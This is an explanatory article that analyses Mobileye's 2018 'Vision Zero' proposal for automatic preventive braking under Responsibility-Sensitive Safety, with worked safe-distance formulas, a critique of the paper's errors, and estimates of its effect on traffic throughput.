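# Mobileye's 2018 "Vision Zero" paper: preventing road accidents without reducing traffic throughput

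## What did the paper propose, and what problem was it answering?

In December 2018, three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras and chips for driver-assistance systems, proposed that human-driven cars should brake gently and automatically whenever they come too close to the car ahead. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) argued that this could prevent almost all road accidents without slowing traffic. Their proposal would change cars but not roads, junctions or speed limits. They claimed in the subtitle that it would not compromise "traffic throughput", the number of vehicles that pass a point on the road per hour, but the paper contains no model of traffic flow.

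The main title comes from a Swedish road-safety policy. The three authors share its ambition but dislike some of its methods.

### The Swedish policy and its targets

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. In *This is Vision Zero*, the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket) describes the policy as a reversal of older thinking, because road-safety work used to concentrate on preventing accidents and Vision Zero concentrates on preventing deaths and lasting injuries. Sternlund's presentation for the same agency, *Målanalys och scenarier för 2030*, says that nobody should lose their life or health because of a mistake. Under this policy, a street where drivers still collide, but too slowly to seriously injure anyone, would count as a success. Mobileye's "Vision Zero" paper aims to prevent those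 minor collisions as well.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two examples of the policy's methods. Speed bumps in towns lower the usual speed from 50 to 30 km/h, which can make the difference between a mild injury and a death when a car hits a pedestrian. Separate green phases at traffic lights keep two conflicting streams of traffic from moving at once. The researchers accept that such measures can save lives, but object that they make everyone travel more slowly. They calculate that the lower speed increases journey time by 66%.

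They also write, without citing a source, that the policy "requires reducing fatalities and serious injuries to zero by 2020". This is a mistake. In Näringsdepartementet's *Nystart för Nollvisionen* (2016), the document with which Sweden's enterprise ministry relaunched the policy, zero is the long-term goal and has no date. The target for 2020 was to halve deaths from their 2007 level and reduce serious injuries by a quarter. Parliament set that target in 2009, according to the International Transport Forum's country report, *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021), and it meant at most 220 deaths. Sweden met it with 204 deaths in 2020, a number the pandemic helped to lower.

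The mistaken date may have come from Volvo. The Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008), which proposed the limit of 220, noted that 2020 was also the year by which Volvo wanted nobody to be killed or injured in a new Volvo. The two goals are easy to confuse, but nothing in the Vision Zero paper confirms that this happened.

The Swedish government wants to halve road deaths again by 2030, from an average of 266 a year in 2017–2019 to at most 133, and to cut serious injuries by a quarter. The latest official count, in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), is 203 deaths in 2025, down from 591 in 2000 and the lowest since the Second World War. To reach 133, Sweden would have to cut deaths by another third in five years. Police also recorded 1,529 serious injuries in 2025, but that number does not measure progress towards the 2030 target, which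 counts people left with a lasting medical impairment. SAFER (2026), a Swedish traffic-safety research centre, reported in May 2026 that progress was too slow, when around 40 organisations published a new national plan with more than 300 measures.

Reviewing data up to 2024, Sweden's transport administration, Trafikverket, called for faster work on separating oncoming traffic, making junctions safe and lowering speeds, the kind of measures Mobileye wanted to avoid. But the Mobileye paper presents a starker choice between changing roads and changing cars than Swedish policy does. Swedish policy makes carmakers responsible for safety along with legislators and road owners. In 2008 the Swedish Road Administration was already looking forward to new cars that would take control when a collision threatened. The ITF reported that by 2019, 85% of new cars in Sweden could brake automatically at low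 speeds.

### Warning, emergency braking and stability control

"Vision Zero" starts from two kinds of driver assistance already on the market in 2018. Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is dangerously close to the one in front, but leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard by itself in the last moments before a likely collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues credit the two systems with preventing many front-to-rear crashes (64% of those with injuries, in the insurance study they cite) and ask why the rest still happen.

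"Vision Zero" argues that automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts too late. In 2018 these systems typically braked when a collision was one to two seconds away. Carmakers had a reason to wait, because sudden hard braking for a vehicle that is not there frightens the driver and may cause a rear-end crash. Official tests gave them little reason to brake sooner, since they checked whether a car could avoid or soften a collision that was already coming, but not whether it could have stayed out of that position.

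AEB is usually triggered by the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, however close they are. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) follows one travelling at 9.99 m/s. The gap closes at 0.01 m/s, so a system set to brake two seconds before collision acts only when the gap has shrunk to 2 cm.

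The example exposes a real flaw in the measure, but it is a poor illustration of danger. If the front car braked hard from 3 cm ahead, at 6 m/s², the cars would collide at a relative speed of only about 2 km/h. The danger is greater with a wider gap, such as 5 m between two cars travelling at 10 m/s. If the front car braked at the same 6 m/s², the time to collision would drop to two seconds after about 0.4 seconds. If the rear car matched the braking at that instant, it would use up 3.8 m of the gap and stop with about a metre to spare. If the system took another half-second to confirm the danger and build up brake pressure, the rear car would need 8.8 m, and the cars would collide. Before the front car braked, the time to collision was infinite, so it would not have triggered AEB.

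A careful human driver leaves room for that possibility beforehand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such a driver "a little bit paranoid", though not so paranoid as to crawl along. They want a system that works the same way, called automatic preventive braking (APB). It brakes mildly as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, even if no collision is in sight.

Mobileye expects most drivers to accept mild preventive braking as they have accepted electronic stability control, which reduces skidding by limiting how sharply the car can manoeuvre. Stability control is on by default and most drivers never notice it working, but those who want full control can switch it off. Drivers who don't want preventive braking could switch it off too, but would have a higher risk of an accident.

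The comparison with stability control is not very strong. Stability control acts when a car is close to losing its grip, which is rare in ordinary driving, but preventive braking would act whenever someone follows too closely, which some people do every day on the way to work. It would take an experiment to find out whether they would notice or mind, and the paper reports no trial with drivers. A driver who switched the system off would also add to the risk for people in the car ahead, who could be hit from behind.

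### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in outline

To decide when a gap is unsafe, the system needs a rule about what the car in front might do next. The same three researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, had written one for self-driving cars a year earlier. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

Mobileye's researchers conceded that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They also rejected proving safety by counting accidents. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours of driving would take roughly thirty billion miles, and the count would have to start again after every change to the software. They aimed instead to prove that a self-driving car would never *cause* an accident, even if other drivers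 might still hit it.

"Cause" here means fault as common sense would assign it, which can differ from legal fault. Under RSS, if another car runs a red light and a self-driving car with a green light has time to stop but doesn't, the self-driving car shares responsibility for the crash. The model builds on rules that driving instructors would recognise: keeping enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes abruptly, leaving others room when cutting in, not insisting on right of way, and taking care where a parked car might hide a child.

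RSS makes these rules precise enough for a computer to apply. Two cars in a lane are in a *dangerous* situation when they are closer than the safe distance, which a formula gives from their speeds and a few assumptions. The rear car must then make the *proper response*, which is to brake until it has either stopped or regained a safe distance. The *reasonable assumptions* limit how badly others are assumed to behave. The rear driver must allow for the front car braking hard, but only up to a fixed maximum. If that maximum is set too high, cars must keep such long gaps that traffic suffers, but if it is too low, the guarantee fails in emergencies.

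The 2018 paper is based on the observation that these rules don't depend on who or what is driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply RSS to cars with a human driver, who steers, accelerates and brakes as usual until the gap becomes unsafe. The system then brakes until the gap is safe again. The original model allowed for abrupt braking, which would alarm a human driver and could itself be dangerous, so they substitute a gentler braking curve.

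The paper also makes a more ambitious claim, which it calls "utopia". If every accident that results from a driving decision is somebody's fault, and every car follows rules that keep it from being at fault, then such accidents should stop. Accidents could still result from failures outside the decision itself, such as broken brakes, software bugs or a camera that misses a car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much the rules would achieve, writing in the introduction that accidents caused by driving decisions "could be eliminated" but at the end that they "would become rare".

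Utopia also requires everyone to take part. "Vision Zero" describes whole regions where regulation enforces RSS on all vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with the off switch it offers reluctant drivers. A region could ban the switch, but that would make the system less like stability control and weaken the case for public acceptance.

### Two stages

The plan has two stages. Stage I is preventive braking against front-to-rear crashes only. It uses the front camera, or camera and radar, that cars with AEB already carry. "Vision Zero" says that carmakers could adapt this hardware and estimates that Stage I would prevent roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. Nearly all the paper's mathematics concerns this stage.

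Front-to-rear crashes are only part of the problem that Vision Zero addresses. Of the 203 people who died on Swedish roads in 2025, Trafikanalys counted 51 in crashes involving a single motor vehicle, with no car ahead to keep a distance from. Another 27 were pedestrians. Stage I could work exactly as intended without preventing most of these deaths.

Stage II is meant to cover the other kinds of crash. It adds cameras facing every direction and a detailed map, which the system's makers would build and update from data that ordinary cars collect as they drive. The cameras would let the system stop a driver from cutting in recklessly or pulling out unsafely at a junction. The map would show what the cameras cannot see in time: where lanes merge, who has priority, where to expect traffic lights, and where a pedestrian might be out of sight. The car could then slow down slightly and early. The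 map would have to cover every road because people drive their own cars everywhere, whereas a robotaxi service can keep to a few mapped districts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that the surround cameras, in high volume, would cost five to ten times as much as existing AEB systems, and regard this as negligible.

Stage II has a lot to do, but it gets only two paragraphs and no formulas. "Vision Zero" says that readers can work out the details from the 2017 paper and from Stage I. That seems optimistic, because the 2017 rules for cutting in and giving way were written for a self-driving car planning its own movements. A driver-assistance system would have to overrule a person who is already turning the wheel, as gently as Stage I applies the brakes, and the paper does not explain how it would do that.

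The map is also the only part of the proposal that touches on road design. Because it would record road conditions and how people drive on each road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that regulators could use it to choose suitable rules for each road and to mark out school zones automatically. School zones usually have lower speed limits, so the proposal leaves some room for the kind of measure it was meant to avoid, provided that regulators apply it only where the data show a need.

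## How does the system decide when and how hard to brake?

Automatic preventive braking (APB) starts when the gap to the car ahead falls below the safe distance. That distance depends on how gently the rear car will brake, so the system has to decide when to brake and how hard together.

### The original safe distance

For self-driving cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated the safe distance in 2017 from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and speeds up in the meantime. It then brakes at a steady rate until it stops. The smallest gap that avoids a crash is

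d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

where

- d is the safe distance, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car;
- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the response time of the rear car;
- a is the most that the rear car could accelerate during that time;
- b is the rate at which the rear car then brakes;
- B is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

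The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the distance it needs to stop from its increased speed, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the sum is negative, the safe distance is zero. (The original papers write b as a_min,brake, because the rear car must brake at least that hard, and B as a_max,brake.)

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a documentation page for a software version of RSS, lists starting values of 1 second for ρ, 3.5 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), these values give a safe distance of 116 m.

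B reflects a judgement about other drivers as much as a physical limit. According to Intel, 8 m/s² is a rule of thumb from German driving schools, but modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, defends using a lower figure, arguing that a self-driving car that had to rule out every possible rear-end crash would have to treat each car ahead as a racing car.

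Under the 2017 rule, a rear car that is too close may switch instantly from accelerating to braking at rate b. That is tolerable in a self-driving car, whose planning software can normally avoid unsafe gaps. Human drivers often get into them, so a system that enforced the same rule on them would often brake sharply for no reason they could see, and the driver behind might not react in time.

### Any braking profile will do

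Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues solve this by separating the definition of a safe distance from any one way of braking. They define a braking profile as a rule that takes a car's present speed and acceleration and gives its speed at every later moment until it stops. The 2017 worst case uses two such profiles, one for each car, but other profiles would also work.

The front and rear cars can each be assigned any braking profile. The gap is safe if both cars, following their profiles, would stop without colliding. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response is for the rear car to go no faster than its profile specifies and for the front car to go no slower than its own specifies. This always allows the rear car to brake harder than its profile and the front car to brake less.

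This lets a designer trade distance for comfort. A gentler profile needs more room, so the safe distance grows and braking starts earlier.

### Braking with limited jerk

For the rear car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues choose a braking profile with limited jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The car brakes gradually harder until it reaches a maximum, b, then holds b until it stops. The front car keeps its 2017 profile and brakes at B from the start.

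Let j be the jerk and a₀ the rear car's acceleration when the system steps in. The researchers take a₀ to be zero or negative, on the grounds that a car can stop accelerating at once by closing the throttle. While the braking builds up, after t seconds,

acceleration = a₀ − jt

speed = v + a₀t − ½jt²

distance covered = vt + ½a₀t² − ⅙jt³

Each line is the integral of the one above it. The build-up ends when braking reaches the ceiling, at T₁ = (b + a₀) / j, or when the car stops, at T₂ = (a₀ + √(a₀² + 2jv)) / j. Let T be whichever comes first, and let V be the speed at that moment, v + a₀T − ½jT². From speed V, steady braking at b takes a further V² / (2b) to stop the car, so the whole stopping distance is

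S = vT + ½a₀T² − ⅙jT³ + V² / (2b)

and the safe distance is

d = S − u² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative.

The time needed to stop should be T + V/b, but the paper prints it as V/b, which is only the duration of the steady braking. Under the printed formulas, the car would drop from a moderate speed to zero instantly. The paper's restatement of the 2017 profile also leaves out the response time. Neither error affects the safe distance, because the formula for the stopping distance is correct.

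More importantly, the new profile omits response time. In it, the brakes start to act the moment the gap becomes unsafe. A real system needs time to measure the gap and build up brake pressure, and at 30 m/s the car would travel 15 m during a half-second delay. The missing term would be easy to add, but it would make the safe distance longer than the published formula gives.

Once APB starts braking, it continues until the car stops, the gap becomes safe again, or the driver switches the system off.

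### A worked example

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no values for j, b or B, so the numbers here are only an illustration. A sensible source for the rear car's values is ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) gives the standard's limits as 3.5 m/s² for braking and 2.5 m/s³ for jerk. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives a higher jerk limit of 5 m/s³ for speeds below 5 m/s. The front car's value is the driving schools' 8 m/s².

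Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the rear car is neither accelerating nor braking. The rear car's braking takes 3.5 / 2.5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the ceiling. In that time the car covers 40.9 m and slows only to 27.55 m/s. Steady braking then takes another 108.4 m, for a total of 149.3 m. The front car stops in 56.3 m. The safe distance is the difference, about 93 m, which the rear car would cover in 3.1 seconds at 30 m/s.

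The safe distance grows faster than the speed:

| Speed of both cars | Rear car stops in | Front car stops in | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 21.0 m | 6.3 m | 14.8 m | 1.5 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 70.9 m | 25.0 m | 45.9 m | 2.3 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 149.3 m | 56.3 m | 93.0 m | 3.1 s |

Nearly all of this distance is needed because the braking is gentle. If the rear car could brake at 8 m/s² from the first instant, as the front car does, it would need no gap. Limiting it to 3.5 m/s² adds 72 m at 30 m/s, and the gradual build-up adds another 21 m. The German custom that Intel mentions, a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h, would give 54 m at this speed, so drivers who keep to it would still trigger the system, and a road full of cars with the system would need more room.

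The result also depends heavily on the chosen values. If the front car might brake at 12 m/s², the safe distance rises from 93 m to 112 m. If the rear car brakes at no more than 2 m/s², it rises to 181 m, a gap of 6 seconds. The second change is plausible because *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* cites experiments in which passengers' comfort limits were lower than the standard's.

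### Why the rear car should not hit the front car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that a car with APB will never hit the car ahead if it starts from a safe distance and the car ahead never brakes harder than B. They say this can be proved by induction, as in their 2017 paper, but they don't write out the proof.

When the gap is about to become unsafe, by definition some gap would still remain until both cars had stopped if they followed their profiles from that moment. The front car goes no slower than its profile, so it always travels at least as far as its profile would take it. The rear car goes no faster than its profile, so it never travels farther than its profile would take it. The actual gap is therefore never smaller than the gap under the profiles, and the cars don't touch.

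If the gap becomes safe again, the intervention ends, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that, because of this induction, a car only has to check the present gap and respond properly when it is too small, instead of simulating everything that might happen on the road in the next ten minutes.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover, software that checks each logical step, to confirm that cars obeying the original 2017 rule in a single lane never collide. This is stronger support than a proof on paper. They also proved that no distance shorter than the formula's would be enough. Their proof covers the original constant-braking profile, not the jerk-limited one.

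The new profile creates a difficulty that the old one did not have. The original safe distance depends only on the two cars' speeds, which can't jump, but the new one also depends on the rear car's acceleration, which can change almost at once when the driver lifts a foot off the brake. At 30 m/s, a rear car that is already braking at 3.5 m/s² has a safe distance of only 72 m, because it doesn't need time to build up its braking. If the driver releases the brake 75 m behind the front car, the safe distance goes back up to 93 m, and the car is suddenly 18 m too close. If the front car braked at 8 m/s² at that moment, the gentle profile would not stop the rear car in time.

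The system could cause the same problem itself by releasing the brakes as soon as the gap was safe according to the formula. The simple remedy is to always calculate the safe distance as if a₀ were zero, even when the car is already braking. The induction then works, though interventions last somewhat longer. The published description doesn't include this condition, and the promised proof fails without it.

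With that correction, an intervention would still typically be brief. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the gap is 60 m when the driver switches APB on. If the front car keeps its speed, the gap becomes safe after about 1.7 seconds, by which time the rear car has slowed by 13 km/h. This small loss of speed is enough because each metre per second shortens the safe distance by about 9 m.

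### Collisions before the cars stop

The argument above relies on the planned gap staying open until both cars have stopped, but the formula compares only the places where they come to rest. That comparison is enough if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car. In that case the gap can't grow again once it has started to shrink, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this assumption about the two braking rates "crucial". The 2017 proof uses it, and Strauss and Mitsch state it as a precondition.

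*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) cites the "Vision Zero" paper for its braking profiles but analyses the original formula without them. The study is not independent of Mobileye, because Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded it and employed Weast. Still, it reports real weaknesses in the model, and anyone can check the collision problem by hand.

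Two cars might be travelling at 30 m/s when the front car, which has poor brakes, starts slowing at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for a one-second response time, then slows at 8 m/s². It would stop after 86 m and the front car after 113 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 2 m during its response time and another 2 m in the next second, by which time both cars have slowed to about 80 km/h. If the initial gap was less than 4 m, they will already have collided.

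Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also calculating how much the gap has shrunk when the two cars reach the same speed, then requiring the larger of this distance and the original formula's result. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, later set out when this kind of check is needed. For cars that brake at constant rates, the gap is smallest partway through braking if the rear car brakes harder, starts at least as fast as the front car and stops sooner.

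This flaw makes the formula less general but has little effect on APB as proposed. APB brakes gently by design, so the rear car's planned braking is always weaker than the braking assumed for the front car (3.5 m/s² against 8 m/s² in the example). If the front car actually brakes less hard than assumed, there is no problem, because it travels further than planned. The flaw would matter if engineers tried to shorten the gaps by using a much lower B for a front car with weak brakes, such as a heavily loaded lorry.

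### Ice, hills and unknown brakes

Koopman and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, which is that a car doesn't have access to the true values of b and B. Worn or overheated brakes, poor tyres and downhill slopes all lengthen its stopping distance. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car and have less left for braking. The rear car also can't detect what brakes or tyres the front car has, or how hard its driver will press the pedal. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

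APB's gentle braking makes it less sensitive to road and brake conditions. Braking at 3.5 m/s² on a level road requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.36, which a wet road normally provides, and slightly worn brakes can still achieve that deceleration. Ice doesn't provide enough friction, so the calculated stopping distance of 149 m would be far too short there.

The long gap also helps if the front car stops faster than the proof assumes, but only if something brakes the rear car harder than APB does. Suppose the front car hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly when the rear car is 93 m behind. If the rear car kept to APB's gentle braking profile, it would hit the front car at about 71 km/h. If the driver or an emergency system braked at 8 m/s² after a one-second delay, the rear car would stop in 86 m, just short of the front car.

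The gap helps less when another vehicle cuts in close ahead, or when the front car swerves away and reveals a much slower one. The rear car then doesn't start from a safe distance, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

A single choice of b and B could cover every road and every car, but it would require gaps that nobody would accept on a dry day. Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of more than half a kilometre when both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface.

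"Vision Zero" proposes dividing driving into many narrow sets of conditions, called micro-operational design domains. One might be a dry, fairly flat divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a steep, icy hill. For each set, engineers would limit braking and prove what distance is safe in the worst case. The car would use evidence such as the temperature, recent rain or a map to estimate which set applied, and would switch sets as conditions changed. For instance, it might become more cautious before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hadn't detected any ice.

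This would allow short gaps on good roads, but the guarantee would then hold only if the car had identified its conditions correctly, which remains a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the mathematics of switching to future work. Switching also interferes with the induction, which has to start from a safe distance. A car following at 93 m on a dry road would be hundreds of metres too close as soon as it recognised ice under its own wheels but not under those of the car ahead. It would have to slow down before reaching the ice, but Stage I of Mobileye's plan has no map to warn it.

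## Would traffic move as freely as before?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect preventive braking to leave traffic flowing because it slows a car only when its driver is careless. A speed bump slows everyone, including a careful driver on an empty street. The researchers also wanted RSS to allow "agile driving", because overly defensive cars would block the road. The only figure they give for the effect of lower speeds is that a journey takes 66% longer at 30 km/h than at 50 km/h.

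The arithmetic is correct for a stretch of road that a driver would otherwise cover at a steady 50 km/h. Most whole trips would lengthen by less, because time spent waiting at lights stays the same. More importantly, the researchers offer the figure as an example of lost throughput, but it describes travel time. They give no calculation, simulation or measurement of throughput, either for lower speed limits or for their own system.

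### Travel time and throughput

In a simple model of one lane, drivers keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and each car also takes up 6.5 m for its own length and the space it would leave at a standstill. At 50 km/h, each car needs 27.3 m of road, and 1,829 cars can pass per hour. At 30 km/h, each needs only 19 m, and 1,579 can pass. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h therefore raises travel time by two thirds but reduces throughput by only 14%, because slower cars can drive closer together.

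On motorways, lower speeds can even increase throughput. *Stochastic highway capacity* (2025) examined variable speed limits, which lower and even out traffic speeds when the road is busy. It treated capacity as probabilistic, since the same flow may run smoothly one day and cause a jam the next. With the limits in force, the road could carry roughly 8 to 10% more traffic at the same risk of a jam.

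The paper's other example, separate green phases at traffic lights, is better because these phases do reduce throughput at a busy junction by giving each stream of traffic a smaller share of the time.

Mobileye's comparison is also fair for quiet roads, where there is plenty of space and drivers notice how long the trip takes. A lower speed limit would make every trip longer, while preventive braking would rarely activate. Busy roads, where cars are already close together, are a harder case.

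### How many cars could a lane carry?

APB sets a floor under following distances. If every car has it, the flow in a lane can be at most

flow = v / (d + L)

where v is the speed, d the safe distance and L the length of a car. *Throughput of Freeway Networks under Ramp Metering Subject to Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2023) uses the same conversion, from a safe distance and a car length to a minimum time between front bumpers, but adds a standstill gap. Leaving that gap out makes the results below slightly generous to APB.

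The table is an independent calculation with illustrative values. The first row uses the values from the earlier worked example. All cars are 4.5 m long and travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Setting | Jerk limit | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at no more than | Safe distance | Most cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild braking, hard-braking leader | 2.5 m/s³ | 3.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 93 m | about 1,100 |
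| Firm braking, hard-braking leader | 10 m/s³ | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 28 m | about 3,360 |
| Mild braking, mild-braking leader | 2.5 m/s³ | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 37 m | about 2,600 |

As a rule of thumb, a busy motorway lane carries around 2,000 cars an hour. The first setting would cut that by almost half. The other two seem to allow more than 2,000, but allowing for a half-second brake delay would add 15 m to each gap and lower the three limits to about 960, 2,290 and 1,920 cars an hour.

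Firm braking allows a short gap but is uncomfortable. The car's deceleration would reach 6 m/s² in 0.6 seconds, which any driver would notice, and braking that hard for a vehicle that isn't there would bring back the problem APB was meant to solve.

The third setting keeps the braking mild but loses part of the guarantee. If the front car braked at 8 m/s², a rear car that kept to its mild profile would hit it after about 3.6 seconds, at a closing speed of about 67 km/h. An emergency system that took over after one second and braked at 8 m/s² would stop the rear car with about 12 m to spare. This combination could be sensible, but safety would depend on emergency braking, without the proof Mobileye offers for APB.

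So a designer can combine mild braking with a strong guarantee only by leaving long gaps. Shortening the gaps means braking harder or assuming that the car in front will brake less hard. Mobileye acknowledges part of this in its publicity for RSS, where it suggests that one country might require greater distances for safety while another might prefer self-driving cars to fit "more seamlessly into traffic". Intel likewise describes the values in its software as open to discussion and regulation. Whether APB reduces throughput therefore depends largely on values that nobody has settled.

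Under the mild setting, lowering the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, the kind of measure that Mobileye criticised, would raise the number of cars a lane could carry by 13%, from about 1,700 an hour to about 1,920. The safe distance grows faster than speed, so a lane full of these cars would carry the most traffic, about 1,930 cars an hour, at only 26 km/h.

### How closely do people drive now?

The effect of a minimum gap also depends on how many drivers already keep a shorter one. In *Adaptive Distance Control* (2023), Lich, Schlender and colleagues at the German car-parts maker Bosch measured this for a system much like APB. They used drone recordings of 89,139 cars on six German motorways and took the shortest time gap each car reached while being filmed.

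Each car's shortest gap was most often about 0.9 seconds, and about a quarter of the cars came closer than 1.0 second. According to the study, one in twelve came closer than 0.6 seconds. Its detailed count is slightly higher, with 7,892 cars (8.9%) spending more than a second that close without changing lanes. A car's usual gap may have been longer than its shortest.

At 108 km/h, a gap of 0.9 seconds is 27 m, which is close to what the firm setting requires but less than a third of the 93 m required by the mild setting. A mildly tuned APB would therefore classify much everyday motorway driving as careless and would have to make many cars leave longer gaps.

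Much of that driving already breaks the rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) explains that German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. On motorways, drivers can be penalised for gaps below 0.9 seconds. Some of today's throughput therefore exists only because people take risks. *Road Capacity and Throughput for Safe Driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang and Wei, 2020) studies capacity under a stricter standard, for automated cars that follow set safety policies and so would not be liable for an accident. Wang and Wei's earlier preprint, *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), calls the corresponding flow "safe driving throughput". A defender of APB could reasonably say that this is the throughput worth protecting. But Mobileye's subtitle promised to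 preserve traffic throughput in general, and protecting only the safe part could still leave drivers in longer queues.

### Bosch's version

Bosch's Adaptive Distance Control switches on with the ignition and works on all kinds of road. The driver chooses a normal gap between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds and controls the speed with the accelerator as usual. When the car catches up with a slower one, the system brakes to keep the chosen gap. The driver can get closer by pressing the accelerator further, but only down to a fixed minimum, which the study sets at 0.6 seconds. If the driver stays that close for long, the system shows a visual warning. The driver can suspend the system temporarily by flooring the accelerator, or turn it off in a menu.

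At motorway speeds, Bosch's system brakes at up to 3.5 m/s², with jerk of up to 2.5 m/s³, the same values as in the mild setting above. But it allows gaps of 18 to 30 m at 108 km/h, where the APB formula would require 93 m. Bosch can allow these shorter gaps because it doesn't promise that mild braking alone will always be enough. When a collision is imminent, the system hands over to the driver or to automatic emergency braking.

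With a minimum gap of 1.0 second, a lane could carry about 3,100 cars an hour at 108 km/h by the formula above, well over the usual 2,000. Bosch's approach therefore looks much less likely to reduce throughput than a strictly guaranteed APB.

Lich and colleagues expect the system to make traffic calmer. They write that driving could become "more relaxed and safer" if most cars had it, and that motorway traffic might change remarkably. They didn't simulate traffic, but based this prediction on how many drivers the system would affect. The 30 people in an initial trial liked the system and felt safer, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how traffic would flow.

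The same study weakens Mobileye's comparison with electronic stability control. Lich and colleagues expect distance control, unlike stability control, to be "a very recognizable system".

### Tests of RSS and similar rules

Researchers have tested RSS mostly as a rule for self-driving cars, so their results apply to APB only indirectly. Koopman and colleagues cite an early test, *How the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Framework Affects Traffic Flows on a Freeway Microsimulation Scenario*, which Mattas, Makridis and colleagues presented in January 2019. It compared RSS with human drivers on a simulated motorway, using various values for the RSS parameters. Varying them is essential because they change the result so much.

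Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, extracted 6,146 episodes of one car following another from real driving on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near crashes, and tested how two automated controllers would have behaved under RSS. They considered the original rule too conservative, so they replaced its worst-case acceleration during the response time with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier, and added a standstill gap. Cars using the modified rule drove faster on average and kept closer to the car ahead, while RSS still made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe.

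With Intel's starting values, removing the assumed acceleration shortens the safe distance for a car travelling at a steady 108 km/h from 116 m to 86 m. APB doesn't benefit from this change because its formula already assumes that the car stops accelerating at once. The study also looked at cars following one another, which shows their speeds and gaps but not how traffic moves on a whole road.

Simulations of whole roads suggest that planning for the worst case reduces the traffic a road can carry. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) reports that an earlier version of its controller assumed worst-case braking by the car ahead, which caused "a significant loss in road capacity" until automated, connected cars were the majority. The researchers then switched to a rule that accepts a small probability of getting too close.

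Ioannou and Monteiro (2022), in *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic*, came to a similar conclusion about lane changes. In their simulations, an automated car changing lanes kept a worst-case gap in both lanes at once. Without communication between cars, which APB also lacks, automated cars that refused all risk could hold up traffic, and only those that accepted small risks matched human drivers' flow. When cars could ask others to make room, they were efficient without taking any risk.

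Ioannou and Monteiro note that single-lane studies can miss this conflict between safety and flow. First-stage APB wouldn't change lanes, but it would react to drivers who did. If a car moved into the middle of a 93 m gap, it would have about 44 m in front and behind. Under the mild setting, the car behind would then have to brake, and so would the car that moved in if it had APB. On a busy motorway this could happen at every slip road, and more drivers would be tempted to move into long gaps.

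Human drivers also create danger from behind. *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) considers an automated car that can avoid hitting the car ahead only by braking so hard that the car behind hits it. Qi proposes leaving an extra gap in front so that moderate braking is enough. Using recorded vehicle movements, Qi estimates that if half of all cars did this, the risk from human error would fall by 80%. This supports Mobileye's case for braking early and gently, but the extra gaps would somewhat reduce the road's capacity, by an amount that varies with the speed of the surrounding traffic.

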